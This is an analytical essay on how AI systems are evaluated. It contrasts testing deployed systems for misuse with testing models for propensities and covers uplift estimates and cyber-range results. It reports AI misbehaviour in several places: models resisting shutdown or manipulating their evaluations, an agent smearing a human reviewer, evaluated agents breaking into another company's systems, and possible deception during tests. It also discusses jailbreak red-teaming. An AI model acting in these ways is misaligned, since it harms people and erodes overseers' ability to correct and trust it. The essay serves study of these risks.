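# If AI Is Only a Tool: Testing Deployed Systems for Misuse and Testing Models for Propensities

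## Two views of AI and the tests they call for

AI evaluations test what AI systems can do, how they behave and what harm could follow. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems test their own products, and government institutes and independent groups also run tests. Evaluators can't test for everything, and what they look for depends partly on what kind of thing they think AI is. Some people regard AI as a tool and expect harm to come from the people who use it. They tend to ask for tests of what would-be criminals could do with finished products. Others think an AI system can also do harm that no person directed, and they want to know how the underlying model behaves without human direction.

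### Models and deployed systems

A *model* is the trained network alone, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Almost nobody uses a model by itself. A person who opens a chat assistant is using a *deployed system*, which is the model together with its system prompt (the company's standing instructions for it), tools, filters, monitoring, access rules and users. A system that does more than chat also has a *harness*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, such as finding a file, reading it, running some code, and trying again after an error. People usually call a model in a harness an agent.

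McDermid, Jia and Habli point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) that the same humanoid robot poses quite different risks in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. The robot corresponds to the model, while the robot together with its force limits, its off switch and the people around it corresponds to the deployed system.

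Any test result is therefore specific to a *configuration*, the exact combination of model, harness, prompt, permissions and safeguards that the evaluator tested. (A safeguard is any measure, inside or outside the model, meant to prevent or detect harm.) If someone adds a tool or removes a filter, the old result may no longer hold.

### Capability, propensity and misuse

A *capability* is what a model or system can do when someone makes it try. A *propensity* is how often a model or system does something in stated conditions when it could do otherwise.

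*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive allocation and still tend to favour one sex or age group. An evaluator who looks only at the system's best work will miss this bias, because it appears in what the system usually does.

More capability generally helps with a task, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A system strongly inclined towards risk picks the 1% chance, and one strongly inclined against it picks the certain $10. Both choices are worth less on average than the 50% chance, although the arithmetic is easy.

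*Misuse* is harm that a person causes with the help of AI, as when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing fake letters from a bank. A test of misuse capability measures what the model or system could do for such a person, and need not measure the AI's own propensities.

### AI as a tool

On the *tool framing*, AI is an instrument, so the threat actor (the person or group behind an attack) is always a human who uses it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as something people can and should keep under control, and argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, reaches a similar view by defining an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on its own conduct, which current machines cannot do. AI can still contribute to harm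 on this framing, since a good tool makes a criminal more effective, but people answer for the harm because they choose the training data, the objectives and the setting in which a system runs. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) presses this point about human choices on lawmakers.

The category-error objection follows from this. A category error is the mistake of giving a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have, such as giving a number a color. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) sets out a rule of thumb from security analysis that treats threat as the product of intent and capability. A burglar who carries a crowbar and plans a break-in has both, but the crowbar itself has no intent, so its threat is zero. A threat model is an analyst's account of who might attack, why and how. If the attacker is an AI, the analyst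 cannot fill in the "why", because a tool has no aims. On this view the threat model is malformed, not just improbable, and no amount of test results could fix it. A commentary for the think tank CEPA adds a practical worry, that "it went rogue" serves as an excuse for whoever misprogrammed the tool.

### AI as an actor

On the *actor framing*, an AI system can itself be the source of a threat, through actions no human directed. The framing's boldest supporters expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop their own goals and strategies. Their main argument is that certain intermediate steps, known as convergent instrumental goals, are likely to help a system whatever its final objective. These include getting more resources, staying switched on and having more freedom to act. A capable system that selects its steps by how well they serve its objective may select these too, though nobody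 asked for them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, uses this reasoning but adds that it does not imply that every capable AI must seek power.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that, in controlled demonstrations, models with broad goals and an opportunity to disobey have manipulated the conditions of their own evaluation or resisted shutdown. Critics reply that many set-ups were artificial and that some prompts practically invited the behaviour. They also say that getting a model to do something once, under special conditions, does not show that it is likely to do so in ordinary use. The last objection is fair, and it is a reason to measure propensities properly.

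A more modest version of the actor framing makes no claim about minds. *How to Count AIs*, a 2026 study of legal liability for AI agents, counts anything as an agent if it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. It explicitly avoids claiming that such a system feels anything when it fails. *How are AI agents used?*, a 2026 survey of the tools that agents use, groups mistakes and misalignment together as erroneous or unintended actions.

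*Signals in the Noise*, a 2026 study of how analysts might detect loss of control, describes a case that shows why this version is useful. An agent was instructed to make sure its code was accepted. When a human reviewer rejected the code, the agent tried to damage the reviewer's reputation. The reviewer has the same problem whether or not the agent wanted revenge. Analysts using conventional threat intelligence would look for an attacker's ideology, financial motive or political allegiance, but here they would find an instruction about code.

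How far does this answer the category-error objection? If a threat actor must have intentions by definition, then the agent was not one, and the objection stands as a point about words. But engineers have long dealt with harm that has no attacker behind it. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose. Nobody supposes that the pump has aims, and nobody concludes that hospitals can skip the test. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in a passage that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, likewise starts from people: loss of control, on its definition, covers the risks that arise when they can no longer dependably steer a model, change it or switch it off. (It goes on to list deception and power-seeking among the possible causes, so the wording is not free of psychology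 throughout.)

### Two questions and four kinds of test

The dispute over whether AI is a tool or an actor tends to conflate two questions. The first is whether to test the model alone or the deployed system. The second is whether to measure how much the model or system could help someone intent on harm, or what it tends to do without such a person. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, and evaluators have run tests for all four combinations.

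Early trials of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, tested for misuse capability. According to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI and a group of red teamers (experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses) tested what the model could do in cybersecurity operations. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested for propensity in six families of language models. They pushed each model's leanings one way or the other, then used multiple-choice questions to measure how far the leanings had shifted. The resulting scores also predicted behaviour on tasks outside the original set, and did so best when combined with capability scores.

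Testing a deployed system for misuse means testing it with its defences in place. Sharma, Tong and colleagues did this in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They put filters around a model from the AI company Anthropic, and red teamers spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get past the filters on many forbidden questions. A full product would also have access rules and monitoring.

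The remaining combination, testing a deployed system for propensities, gets less attention. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes it in ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. ARIA separates red teaming from field testing, which McDermid and colleagues describe as testing in conditions representative of operational use. Because no one plays the attacker in field testing, evaluators can see what the system does in ordinary use.

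| | Misuse capability: what could it do for a person bent on harm? | Propensity: what does it tend to do when it could do otherwise? |
|---|---|---|
| **Model alone** | The cybersecurity tests of GPT-4 that Shevlane and colleagues report | The multiple-choice tests of risk aversion and other leanings by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues |
| **Deployed system** | The red teaming of a model behind filters by Sharma and colleagues | The field tests in NIST's ARIA programme, as McDermid and colleagues describe them |

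People usually take the tool framing to favour testing the deployed system for misuse capability (the lower left cell), because a human attacker faces the whole product, including its filters. They take the actor framing to favour testing the model for propensities (the upper right cell), because a harmful propensity in the model would carry over into every product that contains it.

Both pairings are natural, but neither is required, and people don't keep to them in practice. The safety frameworks of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as McDermid and colleagues describe them, concentrate on what models can do and say less about where people will use them. But much of what the frameworks cover is help with weapons and cyberattacks, which is misuse, so a good deal of the industry's work belongs in the upper left. Someone who firmly believes that AI is a tool can also do the testing in the lower right,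 because they have every reason to ask how often an office assistant deletes the wrong files.

The columns also overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks anonymously over several rounds and can revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. The 272 experts rated one category for weapons and cyberattacks, where a human deliberately uses AI as a tool, and another for "dangerous capabilities", where harm could come about through misuse, misalignment or accident. The study acknowledges that an AI that helps to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities, such as more than a million deaths, at 21.5% over five years if current practice continues. This figure is a expert judgment rather than a measured frequency,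 and we can't tell from it how much of the concern was about human attackers, because the category combines misuse with other causes.

Evaluators had a plan for combining the two kinds of measurement well before most of these tests existed. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues, a group that included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, paired "dangerous capability evaluations", which test whether a model could cause extreme harm, with "alignment evaluations", which test whether it has the propensity to. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if it would be capable of extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They also included the model itself, along with insiders and outsiders, among the threat actors that a developer's security team should consider.

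Shevlane and colleagues include in their list of alignment tests whether a model resists malicious users who try to use its dangerous capabilities. This resistance is both a propensity and a safeguard against misuse, so even an evaluator who cares only about human attackers has to measure at least one propensity. Shevlane and colleagues also asked evaluators to study models both with and without added tools and filters, which extends their plan to deployed systems.

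Both kinds of evaluation have since entered official guidance. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to examine propensities as well as capabilities, according to the Georgetown research centre CSET. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, write in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that checking for deception is already a standard part of safety evaluations of powerful models. Researchers still want better versions of both kinds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes studies of how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities, and assessments of models' capabilities and propensities for undermining human control.

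## The argument from "AI is a tool" to testing whole systems for misuse

Many people who work on AI treat safety as something that a model either has or lacks. On that assumption a company can red-team a model, repair what it finds and call the result safe, and a government can look for the amount of training computation above which models become dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that the assumption is mistaken. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

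1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on where and how someone uses it.
2. A model often has no information about that use, and an attacker can make sure that it gets none.
3. Without the information, a model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so a rule that blocks the harmful ones will block many harmless ones as well.
4. Therefore, with a few exceptions, nobody can establish that a model is safe from misuse by studying the model alone, and the main defences have to sit elsewhere.

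None of these steps depends on AI being a tool, and they leave open whether an AI system could do harm without an attacker. The conclusion that evaluators should stop testing propensities also requires the premise that every threat comes from a human user.

### The phishing example

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a dangerous link or file. An attacker might ask a model for an email telling an employee that a project deadline is close and that she needs to open the attachment. Many honest emails contain the same message. The danger is in the attachment, which the attacker never shows the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write emails at all, even for honest marketers. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person from public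 information.

*AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, returns to the example and follows the attack from start to finish. The attacker's program scans social media for personal details, picks targets, has a message written for each one and then uses the passwords that victims give away. The model handles one small job at a time, and only the attacker's code contains the plan that connects them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox* compares a model in this position to a bank teller who follows every rule, yet something bad still happens. Banks deal with that through spending limits, audits and alarms for unusual patterns, none of which are part of the teller's training.

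Narayanan and Kapoor think the same pattern holds for much more serious crimes. Would-be bioterrorists can already find information about pathogens on the internet. For them, the hard parts are getting materials, keeping cells alive in a lab without infecting themselves, and spreading the result. Most of what they would ask a model is ordinary synthetic biology, so the only way to ensure a model never helps them is to make it refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context himself.

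The claim that the model lacks the information is solid for a chatbot that receives a single request. It is weaker for an agent that carries out the whole attack, because the agent handles the stolen passwords as well as the friendly email. An attacker can still split the work into innocent-looking pieces, but he then has to write the code that joins them, which not every fraudster can do.

The authors accept that a model with a lot of information about its user could judge intent better, but they oppose providing that information for security reasons. Giving the model wide access to personal data goes against the principle of least privilege (a program should have only the access its task requires) and gives thieves something new to steal. So the model's lack of this information is partly a design choice, though a defensible one.

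A company can also collect the missing context without showing it to the model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying users, for instance by confirming that they work at a research institution, and combining this with a risk classification of the generated content. A verified virologist could then get an answer that an unverified user could not. A university affiliation is harder to fake than a cover story in a prompt. The proposal fits the 2024 argument well because the decision about who gets which content happens outside the model.

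### Scope, exceptions and recommendations

The 2024 essay is mainly about misuse, including misuse without malice, such as students having AI do their homework. It also mentions bias, accidents, reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend) and prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the model will read). Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies to many of these cases "though less strongly", but they don't work out the details. So by their own account, the argument gets weaker as the failures get closer to those that propensity tests look for.

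They also allow exceptions within misuse. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anybody does with them, so it makes sense to train a model not to produce them. Another exception is copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally listed sexual images of adults made without consent, then withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot check who has consented. But they still considered it reasonable for developers to block all nudes, because the public loses far less from that than from a ban on emails. This correction weakens the general rule a little. A crude safeguard inside the model may be worth having if its false alarms do little harm, even when the model can't distinguish good uses from bad.

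The argument implies that developers and governments should put the main defences against misuse where the attacks arrive, as they already do for phishing with email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They should also judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what existing models and other technology already make possible.

The recommendation on red teaming bears most directly on evaluators. Narayanan and Kapoor want red teams to build the most effective attack they can instead of asking whether a model can be misused, since "the answer is always yes". Defenders would then learn early what criminals will soon be able to do. In hacking, the attack might be a system that gathers personal information, writes the phishing email, takes over the account, extracts the data and covers its tracks.

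Lastly, they want outsiders to lead this work. A developer whose red team gets a model to produce dangerous text can train the behaviour away and avoid bad press. If the team builds a superb hacking system around the model, the developer can't train that away and has to admit to releasing something it knows criminals can use, so it would rather not find out. Outsiders don't have this incentive, although the authors warn that until shortly before they wrote, much of the evidence on biological risks from language models had come from groups with the same few funders.

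An early-warning exercise of this kind is quite different from testing a finished product with its safeguards on. The red team builds the system an attacker would use, and the product's filters matter only if a real attacker would have to get past them. So even the essay that did most to turn attention away from models doesn't quite support testing only the deployed product.

### Description, prediction and prescription

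*AI as Normal Technology* makes the argument as part of a wider view. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" to compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, but over decades and with people making the decisions. They present this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. The three have different implications for evaluators, which they don't discuss.

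The description of AI as a tool could be wrong, and propensity tests can provide evidence against it. If a system keeps taking steps that nobody asked for, that counts against calling it a mere tool, and evaluators will only discover this behavior if they look for it. Propensity tests look pointless if one assumes the description is correct. Nobody asks what a spreadsheet would do if left alone, and an evaluator would learn more by studying how fraudsters use it.

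Someone also needs to check whether a prediction is coming true. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) acknowledges that their whole thesis might be wrong, and says this is more likely if AI systems begin to improve themselves. They planned to turn their benchmarking project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early-warning system that would detect when agents cross important capability thresholds. This would test only half of their prediction, because they also expect people to stay in control, and capability scores can't show whether people are still in control.

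The prescription that people should keep AI under control makes sense only if they could lose control of it, which is why the same advice would be odd for a hammer. If they could lose control, someone has to test whether the system stays within its instructions.

Their own list of controls rests on the same assumption. Auditors check, before release and periodically afterwards, how well a system meets its stated goals. Monitoring alerts people when the system behaves unexpectedly, and a circuit breaker stops it once it crosses a safety threshold. To set that threshold, an engineer needs to know how the system normally behaves and how it tends to go wrong, which is the kind of thing propensity tests measure.

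### What the authors have said since

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people could control AI without first aligning it, and that this didn't even seem particularly hard. They also held that risks materialise when someone deploys AI, not while a company is developing it. Both claims favour testing deployed products.

The journalist Derek Thompson was more concerned, and in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) he asked whether AI is normal at all. The two authors answered him in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which separated two arguments that readers had often confused. They expect AI to change jobs slowly because organisations adopt new technology slowly, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.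 They conceded that AI might upset the balance between the two in cybersecurity for a time, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also spoke favourably of evaluations before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan still defended the framework as correct and useful "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself.

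The larger revision came in September, after OpenAI agents under evaluation had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking. They now said that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem. Known methods would have prevented the break-in, but more capable agents will need better ones.

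They still regard the incidents as primarily a security failure, and expect an extra dollar to do more good in control than in alignment. The agents were bad at hiding their actions, and the public found out while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. The authors count this as support for their view that AI's dangers grow gradually enough for society to react. By November, in Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they were describing alignment as one part of a broad set of defences, with society's ability to absorb shocks as the part that most needs attention.

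This position is more cautious than the slogan "AI is a tool" suggests, and the people who proposed it no longer say that risk begins with deployment. But people still use the slogan and the inference from it, and that inference has three gaps.

### A bigger test object, but which property?

Even if testing a model alone reveals little about safety, evaluators of a deployed system still have to decide what to test it for. Suppose an assistant has access to a company's email. An evaluator could pose as a fraudster and try to make it write phishing messages, or give it a week of ordinary office work and count how often it forwards a confidential file to the wrong person. Both exercises test the deployed system with its safeguards on. The argument from context supports the office test as strongly as the phishing test, because the number of leaks will depend on the assistant's permissions, whose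 mail it reads and whether someone checks what it sends.

*AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an engineer's version of the tool argument, gives the example of a photograph classifier that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however capable the model inside it is. This limit is a property of the system, as the essay claims, and it leaves no propensity worth testing except how often the label is wrong. The email assistant, by contrast, can do thousands of different things. Its engineers can rule out some of them, but they need to know which of the rest it actually does.

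Supporters of the tool framing can reply with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* that the defences society needs against misuse will also protect it from misaligned AI. A hospital that has fixed the flaws in its servers is harder for both people and AI systems to break into. On this view, testing defences against human attackers also covers much of the danger from misaligned AI.

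That works where both dangers arrive by the same route, but it would not have stopped the assistant from forwarding the file. The assistant had permission to open the file and send email, so it had no defence to break through, and a filter for malicious requests would have found none.

### Tools with dangerous tendencies

Hospitals need to test syringe pumps for wrong doses even though no attacker is involved, and the tool framing gives no reason to treat AI differently. Software can have dangerous tendencies too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers apparently hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. A test for misuse might have missed the fault, since users could trigger it without bad intent, just by continuing to chat.

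"AI as Normal Technology" relies on propensity tests when it argues against worrying more about misalignment. It imagines a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal. The paper answers that the owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it, and that no organisation would trust a system with important decisions before it had behaved well in less important ones. That's reasonable, but it describes a propensity test, in which somebody gives the robot an errand with a tempting shortcut and watches whether the robot takes it.

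So the disagreement may be only about names. A supporter of the tool framing can accept these tests and call them reliability tests. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard reports that Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote a paper proposing that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Safety engineers also have a suitable vocabulary. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* treats people and machines together as a control structure and looks for ways that control can fail, without having to decide whether the machine wants anything.

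Renaming the problem as one of reliability can lead testers to miss some failures, though. A reliability test normally measures how often a system does its job. An agent might finish every task but break a rule on one in fifty of them, and it would look excellent unless the testers also counted broken rules. A system that behaves well during the trial and badly afterwards, as a syringe pump would not, is harder to test for. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this possibility and call deception an engineering problem, to be handled during development and throughout deployment. They point out that defenders have an advantage because they can examine the system's internals. But a team that expects only ordinary wear and tear is unlikely to design a test for deception.

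A more awkward objection is that the tests are poor. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour or just taught it to do well on the benchmark. Cotra takes the danger seriously, but a supporter of the tool framing can argue that, with measurements this poor, it is safer to restrict what the system can do and assume it would abuse any freedom it had.

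For a system whose failure would be catastrophic, that may well be the right policy. It's less attractive for other systems, because restrictions cost money and make the product less useful. A company that doesn't know how often its agent oversteps can't sensibly decide whether to have a person approve every action, one in a hundred or none. Cotra herself concludes that evidence about risk should be more open, which is a reason to improve the tests.

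### Which deployed system?

Advice to test "the deployed system" assumes there is only one, but a single model often ends up in thousands of products. *AI as Normal Technology* itself warns lawmakers not to make developers responsible for risks in particular settings, because developers can't know all the places where customers will use a general-purpose model. That leaves the testing to customers. A bank can afford a red team, but a dental practice that connects a model to its appointment book can't, so it will rely on whatever the developer found beforehand.

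Supporters of the tool framing can answer that other components work this way. The maker of an electric motor tests the motor, the maker of the lawnmower tests the lawnmower, and each tells its customers what they need to know. It's a good answer, but it reintroduces model testing as the first stage of the process.

Open-weight models raise a different difficulty, because their developers publish the trained weights and anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and alter it. The developer has no account to suspend and no conversations to monitor, and whoever runs the model can leave out the system prompt and the filters. As in the phishing example, the attacker puts together the system that does the harm. An evaluator who wants to know what such a person could do should therefore remove the safeguards, give the model the best available attack tools and see how far it gets.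 In the terms of the earlier table, this tests the model alone for misuse capability, so consistently putting the human attacker first still leads to testing the model.

Open-weight models make it less reassuring when a closed product passes a misuse test. In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan put open-weight models only months behind the most capable closed ones, so even if a closed product's filters hold, the same capability will probably be available without filters before long. They conclude that society should use those months to strengthen its defences against the later stages of an attack. For biological weapons, they suggest better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to see where the precautions fail. This is a coherent way to apply the tool framing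 to open weights, but it is very different from testing a company's chatbot, because the "whole system" in such an exercise includes the order desk at a laboratory supplier.

AI companies also use their newest models internally for research and programming, sometimes well before release. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". In those cases, testing the public product with all its filters in place would test the wrong configuration. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that they had neglected the development and evaluation stages.

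They can answer, within the tool framing, that internal use is still use and the company is the user. On this view, the company should be legally liable for what its agents do, and standards for how AI companies run themselves should ensure that known controls reach the engineers. This addresses responsibility without treating the agent as a villain. But evaluators can't wait for a finished product if the danger starts when an engineer first gives a new model access to tools. At that point the deployed system may be little more than the model and a harness, and the person using it doesn't want to harm anyone, so a search for malicious users would miss the danger.

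### "AI safety is sometimes a model property"

Within two months, Cullen (2024) replied to the 2024 essay in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreeing with several of its points but objecting to the blanket claim in its title. Some safety measures work best in the model, others in the product or in the setting where people use it, and deciding where each belongs takes skill and careful thought.

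Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this. Their argument has exceptions, and they say that red teaming and aligning models are not useless. In 2025 they added that alignment can hinder casual attackers and has reduced harmful and biased outputs. The remaining dispute is over how many exceptions there are and how much they matter.

*Deep Ignorance*, a study described by Fortune (2025), compared models trained with and without risky material in their training data. It used harmless stand-ins for dangerous content, such as material related to bioweapons. The models trained on filtered data were less able to produce harmful information and did just as well on most other tasks. The protection was also harder to undo than the usual kind, even in an open model that anyone can download and alter. A filter wrapped around an open model wouldn't provide this protection, because the person who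 downloads the model doesn't have to install the filter.

The tool framing's supporters can reply that dangerous information is easy to find elsewhere, and that bioterrorists get stuck on materials and laboratory work. They can add that filtering can't prevent phishing, since nobody could remove ordinary emails from the training data and still have a useful model. Both points are fair, but filtering seems to help where dangerous knowledge is specialised enough to separate from the rest, and the experiment suggests that some biology is like this. A developer who relies on filtering for an open-weight release has to test the model itself, including by trying to restore the missing knowledge as an attacker would, because the developer can't add other protections to copies that people have downloaded.

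## How a misuse test of a whole system works

An evaluator who tests a deployed system for misuse wants to know how much more harm people will do because the product exists. Collecting alarming answers from a chatbot isn't enough to measure this, because some of the people who ask for help would have succeeded without it, others will fail whatever the chatbot tells them, and the product's safeguards will block some.

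The evaluator therefore needs to know the *uplift*, meaning how much more a person achieves with the AI system than with the best alternative. Researchers use the word loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term because readers can't tell from it how a study worked, what quantity the researchers estimated, or whether AI made people better or worse at the task. The marginal risk of a release depends on uplift, how many people try to do harm, and how much damage each success does.

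### From uplift to harm

A simple formula connects these quantities:

> extra harm = number of actors × probability of attempt × (success rate with the deployed system − baseline success rate) × harm per success

The first two terms multiplied together give the number of attempts. In an invented case, people make 1,000 attempts at some crime. With ordinary tools, 1% would succeed (10 successes). With an unguarded model, 5% would succeed (50 successes), so the model adds 40. If the company builds safeguards that stop 90% of the attempts from getting any help, those 900 would still succeed 1% of the time (9 successes), and the other 100 would succeed 5% of the time (5 successes). That makes 14 successes, 4 more than without AI.

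Evaluators can estimate success rates by experiment, but they have to guess how many people would attempt a mass poisoning. If their guess is ten times too high, the final figure is too. Some decisions don't depend on that guess. In the example, the safeguards remove nine tenths of the extra harm whether people make 1,000 attempts or 100,000.

The formula also holds only if the product doesn't change how many people try. Suppose it leads people to make 200 attempts they wouldn't have made otherwise. With the safeguards on, 1.4% of these succeed, which is about 3. All 3 are extra crimes, so the total rises from 4 to about 7. An uplift experiment can't detect this effect, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

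### Naming the actor

The evaluator first has to decide who the attacker is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes each attacker as partway up a ladder whose rungs include money, training, equipment and accomplices. AI can add some of the missing rungs. An explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to somebody without centrifuges, but a model might be a real help with technical decisions to a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry.

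In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested whether a model helped non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For the chemical scenarios, they wanted people who had passed at least one college course in chemistry or a related subject but had not completed a degree in it. For the nuclear scenarios, they wanted people who had taken at most two courses in nuclear science, with no minimum. Each participant received an attacker's life story and motives, and planned an attack intended to cause at least 100 casualties.

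Such limits make a result easier to interpret, but they also narrow what it covers. A finding about people with one chemistry course doesn't apply to a professional chemist or a group with a budget. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without the model. Entry requirements also can't remove the difference in motivation between a volunteer, who can leave when bored, and a real attacker, who may keep trying for years.

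CSIS lists six things that evaluators should measure, and a finding about misuse should state all of them:

1. the harmful outcome, and the threshold at which it counts
2. the actor, and what that actor already has
3. the obstacle that the model removes or lowers
4. the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required
5. the human work and physical constraints that remain
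6. whether the same capability may also help defenders

The sixth item is easy to forget because the formula has no separate term for it. If a release helps companies repair their software, attackers may succeed less often than before, whether or not they use AI, and the extra harm would then be negative.

### Fixing the baseline

In Amazon's study, the comparison group had a search engine and the public sources it could find. Expert reviewers sometimes rated the plans that people made with the model as highly as instructions from an experienced teacher with a doctorate. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift, meaning a statistically significant improvement of meaningful size, only for radiological weapons. An evaluator who looked only at the quality of the model's instructions would have warned of danger in areas where the comparison with public sources didn't support the warning.

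A baseline without any AI shows what AI adds as a whole, but it will overstate what one company's product adds if an attacker can use a rival's instead. Including rival models in the baseline can hide the models' combined effect. Suppose five companies release models one after another, and each raises the success rate by one percentage point over the last. Each company can accurately report a small uplift, although together they have raised the rate from 1% to 6%. Evaluators can avoid both mistakes by reporting both comparisons.

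Baselines also go out of date. In 2025 evaluations, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones. It later measured a narrower gap in cyber capabilities, though it cautioned that the narrower gap did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps. Someone who tests a new product against last year's free alternatives may overestimate the risk it adds, because attackers could now get the same help elsewhere.

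### Measuring capability with the safeguards off

Before testing people, evaluators usually find out how much of the harmful task the model can do by itself. They switch the safeguards off, because otherwise they would mostly be measuring refusals. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol responded to only 1.5% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work during testing, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for approved defenders, responded to 95%. Evaluators would therefore learn very little about Sol's skill from a low score.

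The evaluator also has to try to bring out everything the model can do, which researchers call *elicitation*. A poor harness can make a strong model look harmless. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that the software around a model can make the whole system more capable than the bare model, and can even allow the system to provide help that the model alone would withhold.

AISI published a demanding test of this kind on December 1, 2026, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising attacks. This range, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. AISI had planted a way in to earlier ranges but did not do so here. It gave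 the models one objective, to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and they had to work out how to do it.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test*). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives its median run as 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, money would hardly limit how often a criminal could try.

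AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The network's machines had automated protection, but there was no human or AI to respond to an intrusion. One built-in Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

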